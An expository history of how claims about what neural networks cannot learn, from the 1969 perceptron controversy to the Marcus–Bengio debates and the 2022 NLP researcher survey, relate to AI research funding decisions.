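# How beliefs about what neural networks cannot learn shaped research funding, 2012 to 2022

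## What it means to say a network cannot learn something

An artificial neural network is a computing system in which many simple units exchange signals over connections of adjustable strength. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of units by adjusting those strengths to reduce error on data. In 2012 a deep network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, deep learning had become the main method of artificial intelligence. Throughout that decade many AI researchers expected deep learning to stall. They argued that such networks would not acquire common sense (the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly all adults share), combine known parts in new ways, or reason. Some wanted to go back to symbolic AI, in which a system applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, and others wanted to combine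 symbolic AI with deep learning.

Opinions like these can affect funding, since agencies, companies and charities pay for what they expect to work, but that doesn't show that they did. People have drawn that conclusion too quickly before. In the 1960s American researchers quarrelled over the perceptron, an early neural network, and most of the leading groups then dropped the subject. The money was already running out before the mathematical proof usually blamed for this appeared in print, and the proof covered less than people remember.

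### Training, benchmarks and scaling

Each connection in a network has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. An engineer can train a network to tell triangles from squares without writing down a rule for triangles. The engineer collects pictures labeled with the right answers, feeds them in, and runs an algorithm that changes the weights a little whenever the network answers wrong.

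A network that only reproduced its training examples would be of little use, because a look-up table can do that. Engineers want networks that generalise, meaning they give correct answers on inputs from outside the training set. The difficulty of a generalisation test depends on where the new inputs come from. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) records two cases from the early 1960s that show the difference.

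In some experiments, Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, used an input grid of 4 × 4 points, each on or off, which allows 65,536 patterns. He wanted to train a network on a very small random fraction of these patterns and have it classify the rest. The test patterns would be new to the network, but they would be a familiar kind of data because they came from the same pool as the training patterns. Marvin Minsky of MIT raised a different concern in 1961, writing that networks of the perceptron type could not recognise a figure across changes of size and position unless the training examples had covered essentially all sizes and positions. If such a network is trained on triangles in the left half of the grid, triangles in the right half are a new kind of data. A network can score near the top on familiar data and near chance on the shifted triangles.

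A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The score measures performance on those problems, and any claim about a broader ability is an inference from it. For example, if a benchmark tests whether a network can tell squares from triangles, but every square in it is bigger than every triangle, the network can get full marks by measuring area alone. Researchers call an accidental cue like this a shortcut, or an annotation artefact if it comes from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples. A network that has the ability can also score badly because the format of the questions is unlike what it was trained on.

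Scaling means improving a network by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers, chiefly weights), more data and more computing power. The Mark 1 perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s, had 400 input points, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. Only the connections into the output units could change, so it had at most 4,096 adjustable weights. Language models of the early 2020s had hundreds of billions. The failure of a small network is therefore weak evidence about a large one, except on tasks where researchers have shown that size makes no difference.

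### The four parts of a cannot-claim

A cannot-claim is a statement that a class of networks will not acquire a stated ability. To be testable, it must specify the systems, the ability, the resources and the time frame. For example, one could claim that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights, whose intermediate units each receive signals from only a small patch of the picture, will never tell connected figures from disconnected ones on large pictures, however many units and training examples it has. A mathematician can prove or refute that claim. "Neural networks can't see shapes" is not testable, because it refers to neural networks in general, gives no resources or time frame, and leaves its defenders free to keep redefining "see".

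The date by which a network might learn something matters more to funders than to theorists. A claim that a network cannot learn something can be a good reason to refuse a three-year grant, even if the claim turns out to be false over fifty years. Marshall Yovits, who ran Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in the late 1950s and early 1960s, told Olazaran that a bigger budget might have achieved little, because Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period" and the hardware did not exist.

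A claim that scaling will succeed needs the same four parts. "A larger network will manage it" cannot be refuted unless it specifies a network size, a quantity of data and a year.

### Five claims that sound alike

Most confusion about limits comes from sliding between the claims below, often within one conversation.

| Name | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation claim | No setting of the weights gives the right answers | One setting that works, even if a person chose it by hand |
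| Training claim | A good setting exists, but training will not reach it | One successful training run |
| Data claim | Training would reach it, but only with more or different examples than anyone could realistically collect | Success with a realistic set of examples |
| Present-day claim | No existing system does it | One existing system that does |
| Missing-part claim | A network will not do it without an added component, such as explicit rules or search | Success without the component |

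Representation claims are suited to proof, and theorists have proved some about restricted forms of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Present-day claims are observations that become outdated. A missing-part claim is the hardest to settle because both sides must first agree on what counts as an addition. If a language model writes a short program and runs it to get an answer, one person sees a network using a tool and another sees a neurosymbolic system, which joins a trained network to explicit symbols, rules or search.

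Claiming that no system of a given type could do something requires an argument about the type. For one very small network, that argument takes four lines. People are tempted to skip it when no existing system does the task, because a long run of failures feels like a law.

### Exclusive-or on a single unit

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. Take a single threshold unit, with weights w1 and w2 on its two inputs and a threshold b. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds b, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it must satisfy four conditions:

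- inputs 0 and 0, answer 0: 0 ≤ b
- inputs 1 and 0, answer 1: w1 > b
- inputs 0 and 1, answer 1: w2 > b
- inputs 1 and 1, answer 0: w1 + w2 ≤ b

Adding w1 > b and w2 > b gives w1 + w2 > 2b. Since b is at least 0, 2b is at least b, so w1 + w2 > b, which contradicts w1 + w2 ≤ b. No weights meet all these conditions, so more training, data or computing power cannot help. Geometrically, the unit divides the plane of possible inputs with one straight line, and no straight line separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1).

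Adding one hidden unit between input and output removes the problem. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with weight −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with weight 1, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off, as it does when neither is on.

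All of this was known before 1969. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and noted that networks with several layers could realise any logical function. The difficulty with several layers was training, because Hawkins could not find a general method for training the intermediate layers. A single-layer perceptron was limited only by what it could represent, since Rosenblatt had already shown that his training rule would find suitable weights for any classification it could represent after a finite number of corrections.

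In the 1980s, researchers overcame the training difficulty with back-propagation, which uses the error at the output to calculate how to change the weights in earlier layers. The MIT mathematician Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, describes an experiment from this period in which a simulated network with hidden units learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, and asks, "Smart or stupid?" The run refutes the claim that such a network cannot be trained to learn XOR. Whether training would also work on harder tasks depends on how the number of repetitions grows as tasks get harder, which can't be determined from a single run on four input patterns.

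### What Minsky and Papert proved

By the early 1960s Rosenblatt was famous. ONR had announced the perceptron at a press event in 1958, and an Oklahoma newspaper reported a "Frankenstein Monster" designed by the Navy. Minsky, who had gone to school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx, argued with him at conferences. From about 1963 he and Seymour Papert set out to establish what perceptrons could do. Money was part of the motive. Minsky later told Olazaran that network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" without getting anywhere, and Papert admitted to "some hostility", though he attributed most of the effort to more fundamental concerns.

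Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied "the simplest learning machines". Their perceptron has a grid of input points, a set of fixed intermediate units that each respond to some of the points, and one output unit that takes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Only the weights into the output unit can change. The order of the perceptron is the largest number of points that feed any one intermediate unit. They wanted the order to stay small as the grid grows, because the appeal of a parallel machine is that it combines many local observations that are each easy to compute.

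Parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd or even, breaks this condition as badly as possible. With two points, it is XOR. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity on n points. Shuffling the points does not change the right answer, so the perceptron's weighted sum, averaged over all shufflings, is still on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of active points. As that number runs from 0 to n, the right answer flips n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times. Therefore k is at least n, and some intermediate unit has to receive signals from the entire grid.

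For connectedness (is this one object or several?), they considered perceptrons whose intermediate units each cover a small circle. Their argument uses a long figure in two pieces. A small change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a small change at the right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add together. If the left change adds x, the right change adds y, and the original figure falls short of the threshold by t, then classifying all four figures correctly requires 0 ≤ t, x > t, y > t and x + y ≤ t. These conditions have the same form as those for XOR, so no choice of weights satisfies them.

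*Perceptrons* proves claims about what networks with one adjustable layer and local units can represent. On networks with more adjustable layers, it offers an opinion. Minsky and Papert wrote that it was their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. Their opinion is closest to a claim about training, since they doubted whether anyone would find a good learning theorem for such machines.

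In a 1970 review, David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people also cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and that nobody in the field regarded the single-layer machine as more than a first step. His point about human vision is fair if the aim is to model perception, but weaker if the aim is to build a useful machine, because a short conventional program can easily compute parity and test connectedness.

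### What readers took from it, and where the money went

Papert later wrote that readers took the book as proof that the whole neural network approach was dead, when it had "demonstrated something much less than this". He blamed a habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that would do everything. In the table's terms, readers had turned a representation claim about one design into a missing-part claim about all neural networks, that they lacked the symbols intelligence would need.

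Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had its own institutions and channels for allocating resources, and which the verdict helped to legitimise. He gives strong evidence that the verdict went beyond what had been proved, but his explanation needs more caution. He works in a school of sociology that declines on principle to explain the end of a scientific dispute by the technical merits of the winning side, and his own interviews contain many accounts of technical failure. Widrow told him that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers, and that this was why he stopped. Around 1965 or 1966, Widrow moved to adaptive antennas, where the same learning rule worked well with a single unit.

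The network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) met the same obstacle and ran out of money at about the same time. It hired one of Minsky's students, learned the programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed a mobile robot, Shakey, to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Charles Rosen, who led the group, recalled that selling the idea took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people he had to persuade "didn't like perceptrons".

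Rosenblatt kept working until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he never got the large grant he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who handled AI funding at ONR after Yovits, was certain that this failure came "well before" the 1969 book, and thought Rosenblatt had offered too few applications. Yovits recalled a general feeling that the device worked in a simple way and had no future. Other causes were unrelated to perceptrons. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 tied military research money to military need, and a Cornell colleague called Rosenblatt a victim of it. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, the law that bound ARPA in this way came in 1973. Both dates are too late to explain the troubles at Stanford and SRI. Digital computers were also improving fast, which helped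 symbolic programs more than it helped the early networks, whose hardware was partly analogue.

In *Foreword, Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) says that whether *Perceptrons* killed neural network research is "the wrong question", and would rather ask what Minsky and Papert understood that network researchers still miss. That is good advice for readers interested in the mathematics, but anyone studying how beliefs affect research funding still has to ask the causal question and needs some way to answer it.

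### Three tests of influence

The most direct evidence that a belief shaped funding is a reason stated in a funding document, such as a call for proposals, an award decision or a budget justification. DARPA, as ARPA later became, gave such a reason in 2018 when it invited proposals on machine common sense. A stated reason may not be the real one, since officials write what their superiors will approve, but it does show what the funder was willing to be seen believing. The evidence in the perceptron case is mostly people's memories. Olazaran found information about Rosenblatt's funding in the 1960s hard to obtain and relied on interviews held some twenty years after the events. Accounts of the amounts also conflict. Denicoff put ONR's money at $40,000 or $50,000, while the Cornell colleague spoke of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, perhaps counting Rosenblatt's work on memory in rats.

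A belief must also have been in circulation before the decision it supposedly caused. The book therefore cannot explain what happened at Stanford and SRI three years before it appeared, although the opinion behind it might have contributed, since Minsky had published his doubts in 1961 and had consulted for the SRI group. Minsky told one interviewer that the book "put a stop to" a literature of several thousand papers, but told Olazaran that the perceptron project "was really dead" by the mid-1960s.

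The last test is a comparison with what else the funder paid for, or could have. The perceptron case is most suggestive on this test. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. That is about $770,000 a year, more than fifteen times Denicoff's figure for ONR. Interest in AI as a whole was not collapsing either. Membership of the main American special interest group for the field grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Large sums were therefore available, and they went to the rival approach. But the comparison also requires a network project that was ready to use such a sum, and Yovits, who liked Rosenblatt's work, was "not quite sure what would have been done with it". Funders also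 cut robotics heavily in the 1970s, including work at laboratories committed to symbolic AI, so a lost grant in those years is, by itself, poor evidence of anyone's opinion about neural networks.

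## What practitioners believed, in surveys and public debates

The disputes of the 2010s are easier to follow than the perceptron controversy, because researchers argued in papers, on stage and on Twitter, and in 2022 a group of them surveyed their colleagues. The best-known critic of deep learning and several of its inventors all expected that enlarging existing networks would not be enough. They disagreed about what to add, how much of it to build in by hand, and what to call the result.

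### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who had founded a machine learning company and sold it to Uber, was the most persistent critic of deep learning. Marcus (2018) set out ten concerns about the method in *Deep Learning*. He had already called it "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines" in a *New Yorker* essay in 2012, the year of the image-recognition breakthrough. His view was therefore public before nearly all the funding decisions of the following decade.

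Marcus argued that deep learning needs other techniques beside it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks. He did not want researchers to abandon deep learning, and compared it to a power screwdriver, a good tool but one that is needed alongside hammers and wrenches. His thesis is a missing-part claim, and the ten concerns supporting it are of several kinds.

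| Concern | One of his examples | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | A person can learn "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition | Data claim |
| Learns shallowly and transfers poorly | A network that plays the video game Breakout fails if the paddle sits at a different height | Present-day claim |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Sentences with clauses inside clauses | Missing-part claim |
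| Struggles with open-ended inference | Working out who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave" | Present-day claim |
| Is opaque | Millions of parameters without labels a person can read | None: it concerns what people can understand about a network |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Missing-part claim |
| Does not inherently separate causation from correlation | Taller children know more words, but growing taller does not teach words | Missing-part claim |
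| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Data claim |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | A vision system took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Present-day claim |
| Is hard to engineer with | Developers cannot guarantee performance on new kinds of data | None: it concerns engineering practice |

Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's paper contain the words "thus far". Read literally, they describe the systems of 2017, and one better system could disprove each of them. The text under the headings often goes further. Marcus wrote that common sense problems essentially lie outside the scope of deep learning, a claim about a whole type of system, but he also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to solve them with it. The paper's example of Google Flu Trends is weak because that was a simpler statistical model from 2008, so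 its failure counts against every method that learns from past data rather than deep learning in particular.

His best evidence came from a reading test in which a system finds the answer to a question in a short passage. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added a distracting sentence to each passage, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A person would hardly notice the extra sentence. Because the drop was large and covered sixteen systems, the result is solid evidence about the systems of the time, but it is poor evidence about systems that nobody had yet built. He also gave no date for any of his ten concerns.

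### Why he expected the trouble to last

Marcus based his argument that the failures shared a cause on a 1997 experiment. He had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had not seen in training, but no odd numbers. Given 15 (1111), for example, a network output 14 (1110). Adding hidden units or hidden layers did not help.

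This happened because back-propagation changes the weight on a connection in proportion to the signal that the connection carried. The last input was always 0 during training, so the weights leading out of it never changed. The correct value for the last output was also always 0, so the network learned to keep that output off whatever the other inputs were.

The claim concerns what the network learns, not what it can represent, since weights that copy every digit do exist. The network's answers were consistent with its examples, which fit two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end it in 0". People choose the simpler rule because they treat all the digits alike. That preference is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learner that favours some generalisations over others. An engineer can give a network the same bias by making the digits share weights. Image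 networks do something similar through convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so a network that learns to recognise a circle in one corner can recognise it in another. Marcus accepted that convolution solves this class of problem, but he saw no general remedy.

Adding odd numbers to the training set would also fix the network's failure. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a network without the right bias needs examples from every region of inputs on which people will use it. This requirement matters less when a training set can cover more of those inputs. Marcus thought that broadening the data worked better for pictures than for language, where the possible sentences are endless. People who believed in scaling later bet that it would work for language too.

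He also feared that exaggerated promises, about driverless cars for instance, would end in disappointment and a sharp fall in AI funding. His largest fear was that the field would get stuck because researchers would keep exploring one accessible kind of model for easy gains and neglect riskier work. He recommended hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI, ideas from the psychology of child development, and harder challenge problems. He was also interested in unsupervised learning, in which a system learns without labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a video, but he did not expect existing versions of it to produce open-ended inference.

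### What the inventors of deep learning conceded

Marcus wrote in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had pioneered convolutional networks, dismissed the paper as "mostly wrong". The two had been on good terms until then. Before a public debate at New York University in 2017, Marcus had sent LeCun a list of points he thought they agreed on, and LeCun had accepted it.

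LeCun gave his own view of the limits a month after the paper appeared, in a discussion at Stanford with Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist there who wanted more linguistic structure in networks. The moderator, See (2018), reports in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* that both men repeatedly named the same weaknesses: memory, planning, transfer from one task to another, knowledge of the world, and multi-step reasoning. LeCun agreed that deep learning was missing basic principles.

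Manning and LeCun disagreed about the value of building structure into neural networks. Manning called it a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data. LeCun called it a "necessary evil", arguing that any structure makes assumptions that some of the data will always violate. He guessed that his own convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. He thought a network without such constraints would eventually do as well, but would take longer to train. He put his hopes in systems that discover structure by learning to predict "everything from everything". Manning answered that a system needs some structure before it can learn that way.

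Manning also said that huge datasets and computing budgets had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics by rewarding simple and inefficient systems over ones that learn at a higher level of abstraction. LeCun gave no clear answer when See pressed him on this.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the method, told the news site Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation because it depended on labelled data. Axios reported that he thought entirely new methods would probably be necessary. Marcus quoted this with approval, but Hinton was also critical of symbolic AI. In 2015 he had compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the invisible substance that physicists once thought light needed to travel through.

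### Bengio's "System 2" talk

The fullest statement of neural networks' limits from inside the field came from Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. On 11 December 2019, he gave a keynote talk titled *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Bengio, 2019). He raised the possibility that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers might be enough, but said the field was "still far from human-level AI". He said networks needed too many examples and human labels, and made stupid errors.

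Bengio borrowed a distinction from psychology. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious, like driving through a neighbourhood you know. System 2 is slow, deliberate and easy to put into words, like finding your way through a strange one. Bengio said that current deep learning did System 1 work and that future deep learning should do both. One weakness he listed was systematic generalisation, which is handling new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. His example was a person who escapes from a car by breaking the window with a headrest, a combination that may have a probability of zero in everything the person has seen before.

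As a remedy, Bengio proposed new inductive biases. One was the assumption that when the world changes, usually only one of its underlying causes does. When you put on sunglasses, for example, everything you see gets darker, but only one cause has changed, and you adapt at once. A learner that represents causes separately should adapt just as quickly.

His group had turned this idea into a way of telling cause from effect. Suppose A causes B, and each can take N values. A learner can store the joint probabilities as P(A) and P(B given A), or as P(B) and P(A given B). An intervention then changes how often each value of A occurs. In the version that matches the true causes, only P(A) is out of date, and it has N − 1 adjustable numbers. In the reversed version, both parts are generally out of date, and together they have N² − 1. With ten values, the learner must update 9 numbers in the first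 version and 99 in the second. The version that adapts faster therefore probably has the right causal direction. This was a direct answer to the complaint that deep learning cannot separate causation from correlation, although the calculation covers only two variables and real problems usually involve more.

Bengio also wanted to extend attention, a mechanism by which a network calculates which pieces of stored information matter at the current step and draws mostly on those. Each piece would carry a name as well as a value, like a variable in a conventional program, so that later stages could track where the value came from.

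This brought Bengio close to Marcus. Bengio wrote in his slides that he wanted to avoid the pitfalls of rule-based symbol manipulation but keep the ability to manipulate "variables, instances, references & indirection". Two months later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) defined the core of symbol manipulation with a nearly identical list: variables, instances, the bindings between them, and operations over variables.

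When an audience member described Bengio's proposal as a hybrid, he said that he was not suggesting a combination of symbolic AI and neural networks, according to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019). He objected that symbolic systems need engineers to write rules by hand, which limits how far they can grow, and that they cope badly with uncertainty. He saw "a path from where we are now" that extended deep learning. In a talk the following February, *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, Bengio (2020) granted that some built-in assumptions are necessary, since no learner can generalise without any, but he preferred simple ones that apply widely.

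### The Bengio–Marcus debate

Marcus and Bengio debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019, after a year in which Marcus had campaigned on Twitter against what he called the "imperialist" attitude of deep learning's proponents. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that he urged them to take up symbolic methods before the limits of neural networks could cause funding to collapse. It describes the debate itself as "remarkably civil".

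Marcus later described the question in his debate with Bengio as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for AGI, in remarks quoted in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020). Both men answered no for the networks of 2019, but Bengio's answer was closer to yes if "deep learning" means any network that learns by adjusting its weights, including designs not yet invented. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and the history of the methods.

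Bengio and Marcus published five replies in the nine days after their debate, according to the organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*. They include Bengio's definition of deep learning and an essay by Marcus with "terminology" in its title.

Marcus has also described Bengio's position on symbols in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus wrote that Bengio had talked in the debate about passing variables by name, which Marcus considered a standard symbolic technique and a sign that opposition to symbols was easing. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a 2022 essay in Noema, he wrote that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". Both accounts can be accurate if "symbol manipulation" means any operation on variables in the first and hand-written rules in the second.

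Marcus and Bengio each defined their terms in ways that protected their positions from refutation. Marcus argued in Noema that a network which learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid. On that definition, a plain network that taught itself to handle symbols would confirm his view that AI needs hybrids, though most people would take it as a refutation. Bengio, as Marcus recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, said that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. If he meant that literally, almost any future success with a network would count in deep learning's favor, and no failure of a particular design would count against it. A funder comparing a proposal for "neurosymbolic AI" with one for "System 2 deep learning" could have been looking at much the same research.

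Bengio and Marcus still disagreed. Bengio expected that networks with better architectures would learn to work with variables through training. Marcus was sympathetic to these techniques but wrote, "I don't think they will suffice". His own claim had also become stronger. In 2018 he had qualified it with "thus far", but in 2020 he wrote that systems which do not reason over detailed internal models of the world will "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's language model of 2019. Given a prompt in which two of six frogs leave a log and three join them, GPT-2 had put the number of frogs at seventeen. Anyone can compare a later model with GPT-2, but Marcus's claim applies only to systems without such internal models. A later network that counts the frogs correctly therefore refutes it only if someone can show that the network has no such model.

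### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Public debates show what a few prominent people thought. The best evidence on how widely others shared these beliefs comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey run in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT. The survey targeted active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this definition, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified.

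For each statement, respondents chose agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option, but they could say that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer. Then they predicted what share of the other respondents would agree. The table counts weak agreement as agreement and leaves out people who took no side.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
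|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | below 40% |
| Strong inductive biases designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | below 40% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | just over 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
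| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The statement about scaling is more precise than most claims in the public debates. It specifies the systems (scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques"), the ability (practical solutions to any important problem in NLP), and the resources and time frame (whatever data and computing power could exist this century). It is also extreme, since someone who expects scaling to solve 95 problems in 100 should disagree with it. The 17% figure therefore shows that few researchers held the strongest form of the belief in scale, but not how many held a milder one. The statements about linguistic structure and inductive biases are modest missing-part claims, because they would be true if even one important problem needed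 the extra ingredient, yet only half of the respondents agreed with them.

A researcher can expect scaling to work and still think that the field does too much of it, so the complaint about too much scale is not quite a belief about limits. People who made this complaint also tended to say that private firms have too much influence (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match) and that the carbon footprint of training is a major concern (0.38). Some of the 72% were probably objecting to who runs the large models or to the carbon emitted in training them.

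Of the respondents, 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, and 62% expected one within thirty. Michael and colleagues did not ask why. Respondents may have expected progress to stall, but some suggested that NLP would merge with the rest of AI.

### How far to trust the sample

The 327 respondents were not a random sample, so the 17% figure could be off by more than the roughly four percentage points either way expected from chance alone. Academics made up 73% of respondents. The United States was home to 58% of them, compared with 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. Only 8% were from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of the association's members. Respondents most often heard about the survey through Twitter (37%).

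These biases skew the results in different directions. People in industry were much less likely than academics to say that private firms have too much influence (58% against 82%). That opinion correlates with dislike of scaling, so a heavily academic sample probably overstates the dislike. Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that a text-only model could understand language (61% against 31%). Those who think so also tend to view scaling more favorably, so the surplus of Americans may have raised the 17% figure.

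The main result would hold even if the sample were quite biased. For half of all 6,323 researchers to believe in scaling to this degree, about 52% of those who did not respond would have to believe in it, three times the rate among those who did.

The way the survey collected predictions may account for part of the 30-point gap between 17% and 47%, and of the gaps on benchmarks and neighbouring sciences. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. Someone with no idea will tend to choose the middle range, which pulls the average towards 50% and makes very rare or very common opinions look misjudged. This cannot account for the answers on linguistic structure and inductive biases. Almost exactly 50% of respondents held those beliefs, so guessing the middle would have been right, but the average prediction was below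 40%, which means researchers underestimated how many colleagues shared them.

### What a wrong picture of colleagues does to research

Michael and colleagues expect that, because of such errors, a young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important, thinking reviewers will not value it, while others fill their papers with defences of positions that most readers already hold. For example, a doctoral student in 2022 who wanted to work on linguistic structure might have dropped the idea because she believed half the field thought scaling would make it pointless, when the figures above show that about one researcher in six did.

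The survey did not measure this mechanism, though it is plausible. Respondents gave their opinions and guessed at the opinions of others, but they were not asked which projects they had dropped or which grants they had decided not to apply for. Michael and colleagues suggest that few of the 82% who wanted more work with neighbouring sciences knew how to get useful results that way, which may explain why they were not already doing it. University researchers' doubts about scaling also had no direct effect on the computing budgets of the companies that paid for large models. The sample was mostly academic, but 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited work of the next ten years.

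### Why answers about AGI measure something else

The same scepticism seems to have persisted after ChatGPT's release. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which included a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI.

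This figure is not comparable with the 2022 result, in which 83% rejected the strong statement about scaling, so the two don't show that opinion had barely moved. The 2022 question concerned important problems in language processing, while the later one concerned AGI, and the surveys sampled different populations. The meaning of "current approaches" had also changed, because by 2025 developers were training language models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which hardly any did in 2022.

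Neither figure is good evidence of what respondents believed about particular abilities, because AGI requires many abilities at once. If it required ten, and a respondent gave scaling an independent 90% chance of delivering each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. This respondent would answer that scaling is unlikely to yield AGI, while expecting it to deliver common sense, reasoning, and each of the other abilities. Real abilities are not independent, which would raise the 35%, but AGI probably also requires more than ten, which would lower it.

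The term AGI also makes survey answers harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues deliberately left it undefined in their survey and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the community should adopt. 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, but only 17% thought that scaling would solve practically every important language problem. These results are compatible, since a step can be significant without being the last one, but a reader who saw only the first figure would get quite a different idea of what the field believed from a reader who saw only the second.

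An answer about scaling also doesn't show what a respondent thinks of neural networks in general. In December 2019 Bengio would presumably have sided with the AAAI majority, yet he expected neural networks to learn to reason. A funder deciding whether to pay for research on common sense needed a narrower forecast of whether a network would be able to answer questions like the one about the polyester shirt before the grant ran out.

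## Common sense and the programmes that paid for it

In 2018 two American funders decided to pay for research on common sense and published their reasons. In February Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, committed $125 million to the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, partly for a new project on common sense. In October DARPA invited proposals for machines with common sense. Both funders held that AI systems lacked it and would remain narrow tools until they had it. This is the best documented link between a belief about the limits of AI and funding. The forecast behind it also became outdated quickly. That same October, a neural network beat the DARPA programme's fourth-year target on one of its five tests.

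### Why text seemed a poor teacher

The argument's first premise is that people rarely say what everybody knows. DARPA's call, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), gives the example "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". Readers know at once that the traveller was flying, not the canyon, and nobody has a reason to write down that canyons don't move. The second premise is that networks learn from what people have written or labelled. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* explained that deep learning typically relies on large amounts of labelled data and makes mistakes because it has no concept of the broader world. If both premises hold, a network will lack common sense, and more data of the same kind will not supply it.

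*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) uses a question about bumper cars to illustrate the problem. The paper's best system was given a sentence about an old man riding a small bumper car and had to choose what several people did next. It chose "get in the parking lot" over "get stuck with other bumper cars". To answer correctly, a reader has to know that bumper cars are tiny and don't drive on roads. ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, had only one entry about them, which said that they are vehicles.

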